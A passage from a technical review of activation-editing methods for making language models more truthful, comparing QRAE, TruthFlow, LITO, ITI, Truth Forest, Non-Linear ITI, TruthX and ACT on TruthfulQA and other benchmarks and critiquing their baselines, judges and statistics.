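*Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents QRAE, a method that uses separate networks to choose the heads and to set the direction for each question.

The first network scores every attention head. Its training target for a given head and question is

$$s = \frac{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert^2}{\sigma^{+} + \sigma^{-} + \epsilon}$$

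where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the head's average activations on that question's true and false answers, $\sigma^{+}$ and $\sigma^{-}$ are their variances, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the two groups are compact and far apart, which suits a mean-difference edit. With so few reference answers per question, the individual targets must be very noisy, but the network can average over many questions. For a new question, it predicts the scores from the activations alone, and QRAE edits the top 48 heads.

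The second network adjusts the direction. It takes a head's ordinary mean difference $\bar{d}$ and its current activation, and outputs a new vector. Liao and colleagues train it by preference optimisation, a family of methods that learn from ranked answers. The reward for an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

$$r(a, q) = \beta \log \frac{P(a \mid q,\ \text{adjusted vector})}{P(a \mid q,\ \bar{d}\,)}$$

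where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The reward is positive if the adjusted vector makes the answer more probable than the plain mean difference does. Training pushes the rewards of true answers above those of false ones, and the reward of the best answer above those of the other true ones. The strength in each head is its predicted score multiplied by a maximum of 20.

TruthFlow learns to reproduce differences between activations, but adding those differences may not change the answer. QRAE learns from the probabilities that the edited model gives to whole answers. This is an advantage because a direction that works well for detection can fail as an edit.

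The results are the largest in this line of work. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, True\*Info rises from 62.0 to 85.1 and informativeness from 89.2% to 95%. Liao and colleagues use two-fold cross-validation, and their ablation separates the two networks:

| Version | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Heads chosen per question | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Direction adjusted per question | 83.3 | 61.3 |
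| Both | 85.1 | 63.3 |

Choosing the heads for each question adds 12 points on its own, but less than two once the direction network is in place. Most of the first loss's benefit seems to come from ranking true answers above false ones, which gets True\*Info to 81.3 without any preference for the best answer.

The 23-point rise in True\*Info is more meaningful than the 24-point gain in MC1, because the training raises the probability of true reference answers relative to false ones, which is almost exactly what MC1 measures. During training, the network also computes its vector from activations on the answer itself. If it does the same in the multiple-choice test, it could penalise false reference answers directly, as Pham and Nguyen's rotation might. A model can't gain in this way when it writes its own answers.

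QRAE ranks heads from all layers together, so selecting the early heads to edit apparently requires running the question through the model once beforehand. Liao and colleagues report only a modest increase in running time.

### Adapting during the answer

LITO uses complete answers, while TruthFlow uses only the question. Other recent methods decide while the model is writing. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that, for truthfulness, it is hard to predict from the question alone whether the model will make a mistake, and a partial answer gives more evidence. The method uses a probe during generation to decide whether to edit and how strongly, and it can backtrack over what the model has written.

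An edit can also be optimised separately for each input. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses gradients to find a change to the attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. On TruthfulQA, its version for ordinary (dense) queries had the highest combined score for truthful and informative answers in both models tested. It also disturbed the model's predictions less than a tenth as much as a static baseline, measured by average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is similar to KL. This suggests that an edit fitted to the input can disturb predictions much less, although computing gradients during generation takes extra time.

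*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats the choice of edits as a control problem. It approximates the model's behaviour near the current activations with linear equations, for which control theory has efficient solutions. On Llama-3-8B, the method raised True\*Info by about 17% and kept informativeness above 96%.

### Adaptation or better tuning?

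To show that fitting the edit to each question helps, a paper needs to compare its method with the best fixed edit, tuned on the same data and applied in the same place. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model gets 30 right at every strength, ten more only with a weak edit and another ten only with a strong one. The weak and strong edits each get 40 right, and a perfect rule for choosing between them gets 50. A medium edit might get only 30, in which case a rule that always chose the weak edit would beat it by ten points without adapting to the question.

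Fatahi Bayat and colleagues come closest. They ran ITI at all five strengths and reported the best result for each model and dataset, chosen with hindsight. This slightly favours the fixed edit. LITO still had a higher TA score in 18 of 20 comparisons. They also tested a rule with no trained network, which takes the model's most confident answer and declines if its confidence is below 0.6. These are the average scores for the three Llama-based chat models over the four datasets:

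| Method | Average TA score |
|---|---|
| No edit | 53.7 |
| ITI at the best of five strengths | 54.6 |
| Most confident answer, with a threshold | 55.9 |
| LITO | 57.3 |

The simple threshold achieves nearly half of LITO's lead over the best fixed strength. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 49.6 with LITO and 49.9 with the best fixed strength. But ITI has no rule for declining to answer beyond the invitation in the prompt, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the choice of strength. One could test this by giving LITO's classifier only the answer at the best fixed strength and letting it accept or decline. If the score stayed near 57, the other four answers would be unnecessary.

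For SADI, Wang and colleagues replaced $A$ in the edit with the mean difference $D$, which makes the added vector the same for every question:

$$A' = A + \delta\,(D \odot M)$$

Wang and colleagues ran this ablation on five other tasks but not on TruthfulQA. SADI's lead ranged from 0.5 points on Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 10.3 on StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a story. But an activation is usually much larger than the difference between two averages, so the same $\delta$ gives a much weaker edit in the fixed version. They don't report retuning $\delta$.

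Another result strengthens this suspicion. Scaling randomly chosen elements did better on all five tasks than adding the fixed vector to the well-chosen ones, as one might expect if the fixed vector was too small to have much effect. Wang and colleagues did tune ITI's heads and strength for their multiple-choice tasks, and SADI's head version beat ITI by an average of 2.4 points on seven of them. For TruthfulQA, they took ITI's scores from earlier work.

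TruthFlow has no comparison with the obvious alternative, the average of its own training differences:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} d_q$$

One could add this average vector in the same layer, with and without the projection, and tune $\alpha$ for each version. If the projected predictions for different questions are nearly parallel, the average would work about as well, and it could be added to the model's bias terms without a flow model. In the paper, TruthFlow scores higher than ITI and Non-Linear ITI on True\*Info in all six models, but those methods edit attention heads, so the comparison changes both the place and the direction of the edit.

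The designers instead justify separate vectors with a two-dimensional plot of Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations, in which the differences for some questions point against the general trend. But the differences must vary when the answers contain different words, so this variation doesn't show that the model needs a different edit for each question.

Liao and colleagues compare their adjusted vectors with a fixed one in the same heads, and the adjustment raises True\*Info from 74.2 to 85.1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the adjusted vectors are trained with preference optimisation while the fixed vector is an untrained average. They didn't test one constant vector per head, trained on the same preferences but without information about the question. *From Directions to Cones* also trained vectors for their effect on the model's answers, and its fixed directions were very effective, so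 a trained constant vector might well recover much of the gain.

They also leave out fine-tuning the model's weights on the same preferences. Their table includes ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which scores 69.5 but doesn't use the ranking of true answers over false ones.

The test of choosing heads per question has a somewhat better control. With the same mean-difference vectors, QRAE's choice of heads scores 74.2, compared with 69.0 for ITI's fixed ranking and 65.8 for random heads. The gain of about five points over ITI's ranking is useful, provided that Liao and colleagues tuned the edit strength equally well for each ranking.

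Among the more recent methods, *Steering When Necessary* has the most relevant ablation. Editing every answer at a fixed strength scored 4.7 to 6.0 points lower on three TruthfulQA measures than a version that lacked only the adaptive strength. That version presumably still used the probe to decide whether to edit. If so, leaving good answers alone adds about five points, even when every edit has the same strength. This fits the idea that knowing when to edit matters more than finely adjusting the strength, which improved ACT by only about two points.

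*TRACESTEER* (2026) reports a similar loss in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Replacing its adaptive gate with a fixed coefficient reduced factual reliability, even though the direction still changed with the text. As with SADI, this result supports adaptation only to the extent that the fixed coefficient was well chosen.

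### When the rule misjudges a question

A fixed edit is the same for every question, so one can at least measure its average effect. An adaptive rule can also fail by misjudging a question or answer and choosing an unsuitable edit. LITO's classifier misjudged about 25% of the answers on TruthfulQA and between 28% and 34% on the other three datasets, even though it was trained on questions from the same source. Depending on the mistake, the user gets a false answer or an unnecessary refusal.

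Existing methods also edit activations when the model's answer needs no correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticises uniform edits for treating every input as if it came from the undesirable group. TruthFlow shares this problem, even though its vectors are specific to each question. It computes its training targets from reference answers, whether or not the model would have answered correctly without the edit, so it isn't trained to leave good answers unchanged.

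*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) tested a rule that sets the strength of the edit by how far an activation lies along the mean-difference direction. Correct reasoning still received 0.394 times the strength given to faulty reasoning. At that ratio, if a model reasoned correctly more than 72% of the time, more than half of the total edit strength would go to reasoning that was already correct.

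The paper's alternative method measures how many standard deviations an activation falls short of the average for correct reasoning. Activations at or beyond that average get no edit, and a cap limits the edit for outliers. This protects typical correct examples, but a correct answer with an unusual activation will still be edited.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that LITO transferred poorly to other datasets after training on TruthfulQA. Training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, gave results close to those from training on the test dataset's own questions. They suggest that TriviaQA's broad range of knowledge helps, but it also had more than seven times as many training questions as TruthfulQA, which could matter just as much.

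Liao and colleagues give a full set of transfer results. These are QRAE's gains in MC1, in percentage points over the unedited model:

| Trained on | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Natural Questions | 6.2 | 17.2 | 8.8 |
| TriviaQA | 7.6 | 6.7 | 14.5 |

QRAE helps with every combination of training and test dataset. But training on either of the other datasets gives less than a third of the improvement on TruthfulQA that training on TruthfulQA itself gives. Liao and colleagues conclude that QRAE does not depend on cues specific to one dataset. A more cautious reading is that some of what it learns is general, but most of its largest gain depends on training on the same kind of questions and answers.

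TruthFlow's results are weak evidence that it transfers to other datasets. After training on all of TruthfulQA, it raised Llama 3's share of true answers from 57.8% to 58.0% on Natural Questions, from 64.0% to 64.9% on TriviaQA and by less than 0.1 points on HaluEval. The TruthFlow paper calls these improvements significant, but the gain on HaluEval is about eight questions out of 10,000.

They had also reduced the strength from 4.3 to 1.5 for Natural Questions and to 0.5 for the other two, and adjusted the layer and the length of training for each dataset. A weak enough edit will do little harm on any dataset. If the flow model could detect that a question was unlike its training data, or that Llama 3 could already answer it correctly, it could have produced a smaller vector by itself. Instead, the designers had to set the strength by hand for each dataset, which a user can't do for a mixture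 of questions that aren't known in advance.

*UniSteer* (2026), a later method that also uses flow matching, tests this better. It builds every method in the comparison from the same mixture of training data and uses the 817 TruthfulQA questions only for testing, so no method can benefit from having trained on the other half of the benchmark. However, the mixture was chosen to cover the kinds of behaviour that the benchmarks measure.

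## Comparing each variant with the original on equal terms

None of the teams that developed ITI, Truth Forest, Non-Linear ITI, TruthX and ACT tested all five methods on the same model, with the same judge and the same training answers. Someone choosing between the methods would want that comparison. Each team compared its own method with a few alternatives, and scores depend so much on the set-up that the same unedited model can score 27 points higher in one paper than in another.

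### What each team tested

The table covers experiments from the papers on ITI (Li and colleagues), TruthX (Zhang and colleagues), ACT (Wang and colleagues), Truth Forest and Non-Linear ITI (Samsung). The KL values are for each method's main version, measured on LLaMA-7B for ITI, Truth Forest and ACT, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat for Non-Linear ITI.

| | ITI | Truth Forest | Non-Linear ITI | TruthX | ACT |
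|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3, all 7B | 5, all 7B | 1, 7B | 13, from 6B to 13B | 9, from 7B to 65B |
| Data split | Two-fold | Two-fold | Not stated in the paper; two-fold in its code | Two-fold, one true and one false answer per question | Two-fold |
| Scores | True\*Info, True, MC1 | True\*Info, True, MC1 | MC1, MC2 | True\*Info, True, Info, MC1 to MC3 | True\*Info, True, BLEURT, MC1, MC2 |
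| Judge | GPT-judge | GPT-judge | None | Fine-tuned GPT-3 models | Fine-tuned davinci-002 |
| Runs | 3 to 5 | 4 | Not reported | Not reported for main results | Not reported |
| KL | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.43 | Not reported | 0.24 |
| Rivals tested | Prompting, fine-tuning, CCS | Prompting, ITI | ITI | ITI, Truth Forest | Prompting, ITI, CCS, two other edits |
| Rivals copied from other papers | None | Fine-tuning, CCS | Truth Forest | Fine-tuning, CCS, four decoding methods | None stated |
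| Other benchmarks | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, MMLU | Natural Questions | ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, FACTOR | Natural Questions, MMLU |
| Human raters | Blind check, no figures | Informal inspection | None | None | Ten |

Wang and colleagues used BLEURT, a measure of similarity between texts, to check whether an answer was closer to a true reference answer than to any false one. The decoding methods in the TruthX column change how the model picks words, for example by comparing the predictions of a strong and a weak model, and don't edit activations. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answers their edited model wrote, but this doesn't show how much the edit changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

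Only the ITI and Truth Forest papers give a standard deviation for their main results. For the other three methods, a reader can't tell how much the score would change with a different split of the questions.

### The same edit with three different scores

Three of the papers tested ITI with the mean-difference direction on LLaMA-7B, so comparing their results is the best way to see how much the set-up matters.

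| | ITI paper | Truth Forest paper | ACT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| True\*Info, no edit | 30.5 | 29.6 | 23.1 |
| True\*Info, ITI | 42.3 | 42.1 | 29.9 |
| True, no edit | 31.6 | 30.6 | 24.0 |
| True, ITI | 45.1 | 45.4 | 38.1 |
| MC1, no edit | 25.7 | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| MC1, ITI | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| KL, ITI | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

The Truth Forest result is almost identical to the original. Some of that similarity is due to chance, because ITI's True\*Info had a standard deviation across runs of about five points in one paper and six in the other.

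ITI scores 12 points lower in the ACT paper than in the ITI paper. Wang and colleagues had to replace the retired GPT-judge, and with the new judge the unedited model also scores 7.4 points lower, which accounts for more than half of the gap.

Informativeness accounts for the rest. ITI raised the share of true answers by about 14 points in all three papers. But the share of informative answers fell from 96% to 78% in the ACT paper, and only from 97% to 94% in the ITI paper. The edit in the ACT experiments was probably much stronger, since its KL divergence was nearly three times as high. The new judge for informativeness may also have been stricter.

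Comparing scores across papers could be badly misleading. When Wang and colleagues ran both ACT and ITI, ACT scored 12 points higher. The published scores would suggest a tie, because ACT's True\*Info on LLaMA-7B is 42.3, the same as Li and colleagues reported for ITI.

MC1 is the easiest score to compare across papers because it needs no judge and the three papers report scores within half a point of each other, both with and without the edit. However, a model with a very high MC1 can still write mostly false answers, as SADI's hidden-state version did.

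### One unedited model, very different levels of truthfulness

Llama-2-7B-Chat appears in four of the papers. These are its scores before any edit:

| Paper | True (%) | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Forest | 63.0 | 58.6 | 33.7 |
| Non-Linear ITI | – | – | 33.5 |
| TruthX | 37.0 | 31.9 | 34.6 |
| ACT | 61.8 | 48.6 | 33.8 |

This model's starting MC1 score again varies by about one point, but its starting True\*Info score is almost 27 points lower in TruthX than in Truth Forest. TruthX raises True\*Info to 65.5 and Truth Forest raises it to 76.7, but the final scores can't show which method is better because the starting scores differ so much.

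The unedited model gave different answers in the Truth Forest and ACT papers to three of six questions that both papers list. The prompt does not appear to be the cause, because both papers print the same one, an instruction followed by six trivia questions with answers.

When asked about a Polish politician named Donald, for example, the model answered "Donald Trump" in one paper and "I have no comment" in the other. The first answer is false, while the second counts as truthful. Small differences in software or numerical precision may be enough to change an answer.

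The judge is a more likely explanation for the low score in the TruthX paper. The unedited model gave identical answers in the TruthX and ACT papers when asked who you would see at 123 Sesame Street. This suggests that the prompts were similar, although a single answer is weak evidence. Human raters in the ACT study judged 57.1% of this model's answers true, which is much closer to 61.8% than to 37.0%.

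Zhang and colleagues also scored Truth Forest from its published outputs and got a True\*Info of 54.6, compared with 76.7 in the *Truth Forest* paper. Its gain over the unedited model changed much less, from 18.1 points to 22.7. Gains therefore seem to depend less on the judge than scores do, though a difference of four or five points is still as large as some of the improvements in dispute.

### Results copied from other papers

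Some of the scores for competing methods come from other researchers' experiments. The TruthX table for Llama-2-7B-Chat lists a True\*Info score of 36.1 for supervised fine-tuning and 33.4 for CCS. Li and colleagues reported the same True\*Info, truthfulness and MC1 scores for LLaMA-7B, a different model.

In the TruthX table, CCS appears to lower MC1 from 34.6 to 26.2, but in the original experiment it raised LLaMA-7B's score from 25.7 to 26.2. Neither of the two copied rows is useful for comparison, because the table sets them against the wrong model. The Truth Forest paper copies the same two results but compares them with the right model and marks them as coming from elsewhere.

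Samsung's team also copied its Truth Forest figures from the Truth Forest paper, which reports the same MC1 of 39.3, cross-entropy of 2.59 and KL of 0.22 for Llama 2-Chat. The comparison is fair only if both teams used the same prompt, and Samsung's paper mentions few-shot prompting but doesn't include the examples.

The prompts appear to have been at least similar, since the unedited model's MC1 was 33.5 in Samsung's experiments and 33.7 in the Truth Forest paper, a difference of about one question. If Samsung had put TruthfulQA examples in the prompt, the baseline would probably have been much higher, because such examples raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 by seven to ten points in the ITI, Truth Forest and ACT papers. Samsung more likely used the six trivia questions, but this is an inference from the scores.

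Copying Truth Forest's result into Samsung's table slightly distorts the comparison of side effects. Truth Forest raised cross-entropy by 0.13 in its own experiments, from 2.46 to 2.59. The unedited model in Samsung's table starts at 2.53, so the increase there appears to be only 0.06.

### Each variant against ITI in its own paper

Comparisons within a paper avoid most of these problems, because one team scored both methods on the same model.

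| Variant | Model | Score | No edit | ITI | Variant | KL, ITI | KL, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Forest | LLaMA-7B | True\*Info | 29.6 | 42.1 | 50.2 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Truth Forest | LLaMA-7B | MC1 | 25.6 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| ACT | LLaMA-7B | True\*Info | 23.1 | 29.9 | 42.3 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| ACT | LLaMA-7B | MC1 | 25.3 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Non-Linear ITI | Llama-2-7B-Chat | MC1 | 33.5 | 36.4 | 50.2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
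| TruthX | Llama-2-7B-Chat | True\*Info | 31.9 | 32.4 | 65.5 | – | – |
| TruthX | Llama-2-7B-Chat | MC1 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 54.2 | – | – |

Truth Forest and ACT both beat ITI on written answers while disturbing the model less. On MC1, which measures how the model ranks the reference answers, they tie with ITI, since a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points is only one or two questions.

Non-Linear ITI has a large lead on MC1, but the Samsung researchers didn't test whether the edited model writes better answers. They left out generated answers because multiple-choice scores don't depend on a judge model that OpenAI might change. That concern is reasonable given what happened to GPT-judge, but it means chatbot developers have no direct evidence about the quality of generated answers.

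TruthX has the largest lead over ITI, but it was compared with the weakest version of ITI. In these tests, ITI gains half a point on True\*Info and nothing on MC1, although Samsung measured an MC1 gain of 2.8 points on the same model. Zhang and colleagues used the released ITI model as it was, but tuned TruthX's strength separately for written answers and multiple choice. Tuning ITI well would probably have narrowed the 33-point gap, but seems unlikely to have closed it on its own.

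### Checking the judge against people

Of the five teams, only Wang and colleagues published human ratings. They recruited ten people with at least a master's degree, two each from medicine, science and engineering, law, education, and linguistics, and paid them $10 an hour. The raters checked each answer against reliable sources and judged whether it was useful.

| Model | Automatic judge, true (%) | Human raters (%) |
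|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 24.0 | 23.4 ± 3.8 |
| LLaMA-7B with ACT | 58.0 | 47.9 ± 5.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 61.8 | 57.1 ± 4.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat with ACT | 73.3 | 71.1 ± 6.1 |

On LLaMA-7B, truthfulness rose by 34 points in the judge's scores and by 24.5 in the human raters' scores. The two scores were nearly the same for the unedited model, but the judge's score for the edited model was ten points higher than the raters'. With human scores, the 142% improvement reported in the abstract would be 105%.

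The paper doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations across the ten raters, the human average is much more precise than they suggest, and the judge clearly scored too high. If they are standard errors, the judge's score is about two standard errors above the human average, so it is probably still too high.

On Llama 2-Chat, the edit gained 14 points in the raters' scores and only 11.5 in the judge's, so the judge's scoring didn't favour the edit there. Perhaps the judge misscores the particular answers that LLaMA-7B gives after editing, but two models are too few to show a pattern.

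This check supports the claim that ACT makes answers more truthful, but it doesn't show that ACT beats ITI, because the raters saw no answers from ITI. The paper doesn't report how many answers each rater marked, or whether the raters knew which model had written each answer. If they marked only questions from their own fields, they would have skipped many of TruthfulQA's questions about superstitions, proverbs and fiction, which the judge's score includes.

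Even an accurate judge can give high scores to unhelpful answers. *Truth Forest* lists answers from Llama 2-Chat that the edit corrected, including 14 of 23 in the category on people who are easily confused with one another. In ten of the first 12, the model replaced a wrong name with "I have no comment". TruthfulQA's rules allow this, but calling these answers "corrected" overstates the improvement.

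Another correction concerns an Alexander Payne film whose title begins with "Citizen". The unedited model wrongly answered "Citizen Kane". The edited model replied that *Citizen Kane* is a classic film directed by Orson Welles, which is true but still names the wrong film.

The list also contains some puzzling labels. In the category with the film question, it shows three answers as becoming incorrect after the edit, but two of them, about Boston sports teams, have exactly the same wording before and after. GPT-judge seems to label the same text consistently, since the unedited model's score hardly changed between runs, so a sorting mistake is more likely than a change of verdict.

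### Tests outside TruthfulQA

All five teams also tested their methods on other benchmarks. A dash means the paper gives no result for ITI or has no variant to compare.

| Benchmark | Paper | No edit | ITI | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | ITI | 46.6 | 51.3 | – |
| Natural Questions | Truth Forest | 43.9 | – | 44.3 |
| Natural Questions | ACT | 50.6 | – | 52.5 |
| Natural Questions | TruthX | 54.9 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
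| TriviaQA | ITI | 89.6 | 91.1 | – |
| TriviaQA | TruthX | 66.8 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| MMLU | ITI | 35.7 | 40.2 | – |
| MMLU | ACT | 35.0 | – | 36.9 |
| MMLU | Non-Linear ITI | 38.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| ARC | Non-Linear ITI | 41.2 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| OpenBookQA | Non-Linear ITI | 27.3 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| FACTOR, news | TruthX | 64.7 | 53.3 | 65.8 |
| FACTOR, expert | TruthX | 64.8 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| FACTOR, wiki | TruthX | 57.0 | 43.8 | 57.2 |

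On Natural Questions, ITI gained 4.7 points in its own paper, while Truth Forest gained 0.4 and ACT gained 1.9 in theirs. These results don't show that the variants generalise worse than ITI, because the Truth Forest and ACT papers don't include ITI's score on their versions of the test.

Those versions evidently differ, because the unedited model's score ranges from 43.9 to 50.6, although the model is LLaMA-7B in the ITI and ACT papers and presumably in the Truth Forest paper too. Li and colleagues took the true answer to each question from the dataset and asked GPT-4 to write a false one that sounded as plausible as possible. If each team generated its own false answers, some sets would have been harder than others.

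With one true and one false answer per question, random guessing would score 50%. LLaMA-7B scored slightly below that in the ITI paper, and ITI raised its score to about 50%. In the Truth Forest paper, the model scored below 50% both before and after the edit. A gain of a few points around chance is weak evidence that an edit brings out knowledge. The low scores don't mean that the model knows nothing, though, because the false answers were written to be tempting.

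ITI's results on MMLU are also hard to reconcile. ITI raised the score by 4.5 points in its own paper but by only 0.1 in Samsung's. Li and colleagues used LLaMA-7B and a standard testing toolkit, while Samsung used Llama-2-7B-Chat and scored MMLU the same way as TruthfulQA. Samsung's edit was also very weak here, with a KL of 0.04, so it could hardly have changed many answers.

Samsung's researchers must have changed the edit settings for each benchmark. They measured KL on general web text, so a fixed edit would have had the same value on every benchmark, but ITI's KL was 0.40 on TruthfulQA, 0.12 on ARC, 0.04 on MMLU and 0.40 on OpenBookQA, and Non-Linear ITI's varied too. Li and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for TruthfulQA. Only their procedure shows what happens when a user sets the edit once and then asks about many subjects.

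Non-Linear ITI still beat ITI on all three of Samsung's additional benchmarks, by 1.8 to 3.9 points, compared with 13.8 on TruthfulQA. Its KL was higher than ITI's on ARC and MMLU, so some of its lead there could come from a stronger edit. On OpenBookQA it scored higher with a lower KL, which makes that result the most convincing.

TruthX's advantage over ITI shrinks even more outside TruthfulQA. It beat ITI by almost 20 points of MC1 on TruthfulQA, but by only 1.8 points on Natural Questions and 0.8 on TriviaQA. Compared with the unedited model, it gained 4.7 points on Natural Questions and almost nothing on TriviaQA.

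FACTOR tests whether a model ranks the true continuation of a passage above false ones. TruthX changed these scores by about one point or less, while ITI lowered them by 11 to 13 points. A fixed shift learned from short answers may reduce accuracy on ordinary prose, and the released ITI model may apply its edit too strongly for this kind of text. Although the result comes from a paper proposing a competing method, it matters for anyone who wants to leave an edit on for all tasks.

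In all of these tests, the model only had to choose among given answers. None of the five papers tests written answers to questions from outside TruthfulQA, even though people use chatbots to get written answers. The evidence that any variant beats ITI on written answers therefore comes from TruthfulQA alone.

### How much error 817 questions leave

TruthfulQA's questions are a sample of the many misleading questions that someone could ask, so a score on them is only an estimate. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error is

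$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 817$, the standard error is 1.75 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, each way. At a score of 30%, it extends about 3.1 points each way.

The error in the difference between two methods is larger if each is tested on a separate set of 817 questions than if both are tested on the same set. With separate sets and scores around 50%, the interval for the difference is about 4.8 points each way, so a three-point lead would be weak evidence that one method is better.

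But two methods tested on TruthfulQA answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If only the variant is right on $b$ questions and only ITI on $c$, the variant's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

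Suppose the variant leads by 24 questions, or 2.9 points. If it is right on 53 questions that ITI gets wrong, and wrong on 29 that ITI gets right, the 95% interval is only ±2.2 points and the lead is probably real. If those counts are 176 and 152, the lead is the same but the interval is ±4.3 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The two total scores alone don't show which case applies.

The answers that Li and colleagues print show roughly how much pairing helps. Across the 72 questions in the categories on superstitions, stereotypes, subjective questions and weather, ITI made 27 false answers true and three true answers false. The interval for the gain is ±15.4 points if the pairing is ignored and ±12.8 points if it is used. Pairing narrows the interval only modestly because ITI changed the verdict on 30 of the 72 questions. Two similar edits would probably disagree on fewer questions,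 and pairing would then help more.

A paired test needs a score for each answer, which a product of two overall percentages doesn't provide, so teams would have to count an answer as a success only if it is both true and informative. This would also avoid the problems the product causes when a model becomes more cautious.

Scores vary between runs as well as with the choice of questions. On True\*Info, ITI's standard deviation across runs is about five points, nearly three times the standard error from the choice of questions. On MC1, the standard deviation across runs is only 0.4 points. The main source of uncertainty is therefore the data split and the probes trained on it for written answers, and the choice of questions for multiple choice.

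In the table of direct comparisons, Non-Linear ITI and TruthX lead on MC1 by more than sampling error can explain. Truth Forest leads ITI by 8.1 points on True\*Info, with a standard error of about 3.2 across its four runs, so it is probably better in those conditions. ACT's 12-point lead would be convincing if its results had a spread similar to Truth Forest's, but the ACT paper doesn't report the spread.

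Outside TruthfulQA, Truth Forest gains 0.4 points on Natural Questions, or about 14 of the 3,610 questions. That gain could be statistically distinguished from zero only if the edit changed whether the answer was marked correct on about 50 questions or fewer.

### What a fair test would control

The most important control is to give both methods activations from the same tokens. The choice of tokens accounted for most of Truth Forest's gain and much of Non-Linear ITI's, and ITI can compute its mean difference from those tokens too. If a variant beats ITI only when ITI reads the last token, a user might as well keep ITI and change which tokens it reads.

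A fair comparison also gives both methods the same amount of tuning. If a team tries 20 equally good settings and picks the one with the best score on the test questions, that score will be too high by up to three points. The bias is smaller in practice because all the settings are tested on the same questions, but it favours whichever method was tried with more settings. Choosing settings on questions not used for the final score removes the bias.

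A stronger edit can look like a better one, so the methods should be compared at the same KL. Samsung came closest to this by plotting MC1 against KL for many settings of both methods on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Non-Linear ITI scored higher at every KL level tested. But KL may not capture everything the edit disrupts. In Samsung's main comparison, the two methods had nearly the same KL, yet Non-Linear ITI raised cross-entropy by 0.32 and ITI raised it by 0.12. A careful test would therefore report both KL and cross-entropy.

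One judge should then score all the written answers together, including those from the unedited model. People who don't know which method produced each answer should check a sample from every method, since the judge's error on LLaMA-7B was much larger after the edit than before it. The answers should be public so that others can score them again when the judge is no longer available.

The comparison should use several random splits, with both methods trained and tested on the same halves each time. With a standard deviation of five points, it takes about 24 runs to estimate one method's average True\*Info to within two points. Sharing splits should reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the difference between methods, because a split that happens to suit one mean-difference edit will probably suit another. More splits can't reduce the error from having only 817 questions, so detecting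 a lead of one or two points would also require new questions.

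## What other teams found when they ran these methods

Other teams have run all four variants, usually as baselines for their own new methods. In three papers with such comparisons, most of the gains are much smaller than in the original papers, and some disappear. TruthX achieved a large gain in one of the three papers, but that test used the TruthX designers' code and trained weights.

Hu, He and colleagues (2024) made the earliest comparison, in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*. The other two are in the *TruthFlow* paper and the QRAE paper by Liao and colleagues.

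| Variant | Who ran it | Model | Source of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Forest | Hu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Published model or outputs |
| Truth Forest | Liao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Not stated |
| Non-Linear ITI | *TruthFlow* | Six chat models | Not stated, presumably retrained |
| TruthX | Hu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Official code and checkpoint |
| TruthX | *TruthFlow* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Apparently the released version |
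| TruthX | Liao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Not stated |
| ACT | Liao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Not stated |

### TruthX from its released checkpoint

Hu and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method and tested whether it still helped when combined with TruthX. They used the trained autoencoder that ICTNLP had released for the Llama-2-7B base model.

| Llama-2-7B | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, wiki |
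|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.60 | 37.76 | 72.20 | 58.65 |
| TruthX | 50.67 | 70.94 | 63.70 | 62.26 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.48 | 38.62 | 74.90 | 61.06 |
| Fine-tuning and TruthX | 51.41 | 74.00 | 65.44 | 63.66 |

TruthX gained 26 points on MC1, more than the 20 points that Zhang and colleagues reported for the chat model. So teams other than its designers can also get high multiple-choice scores with it. But this test mainly confirms that the released files work as described. It doesn't show that another team could train an autoencoder that works as well.

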